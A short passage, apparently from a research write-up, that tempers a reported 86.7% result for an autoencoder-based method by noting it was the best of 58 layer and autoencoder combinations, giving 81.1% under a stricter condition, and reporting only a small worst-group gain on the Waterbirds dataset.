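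The 86.7% figure is the best result from 58 combinations of layer and autoencoder, so it probably overstates what to expect. Under a stricter condition, the best result was 81.1%. The method also helped much less on Waterbirds, a dataset where the background often misleads classifiers about the type of bird. Under the stricter condition, accuracy for the worst group there rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%.
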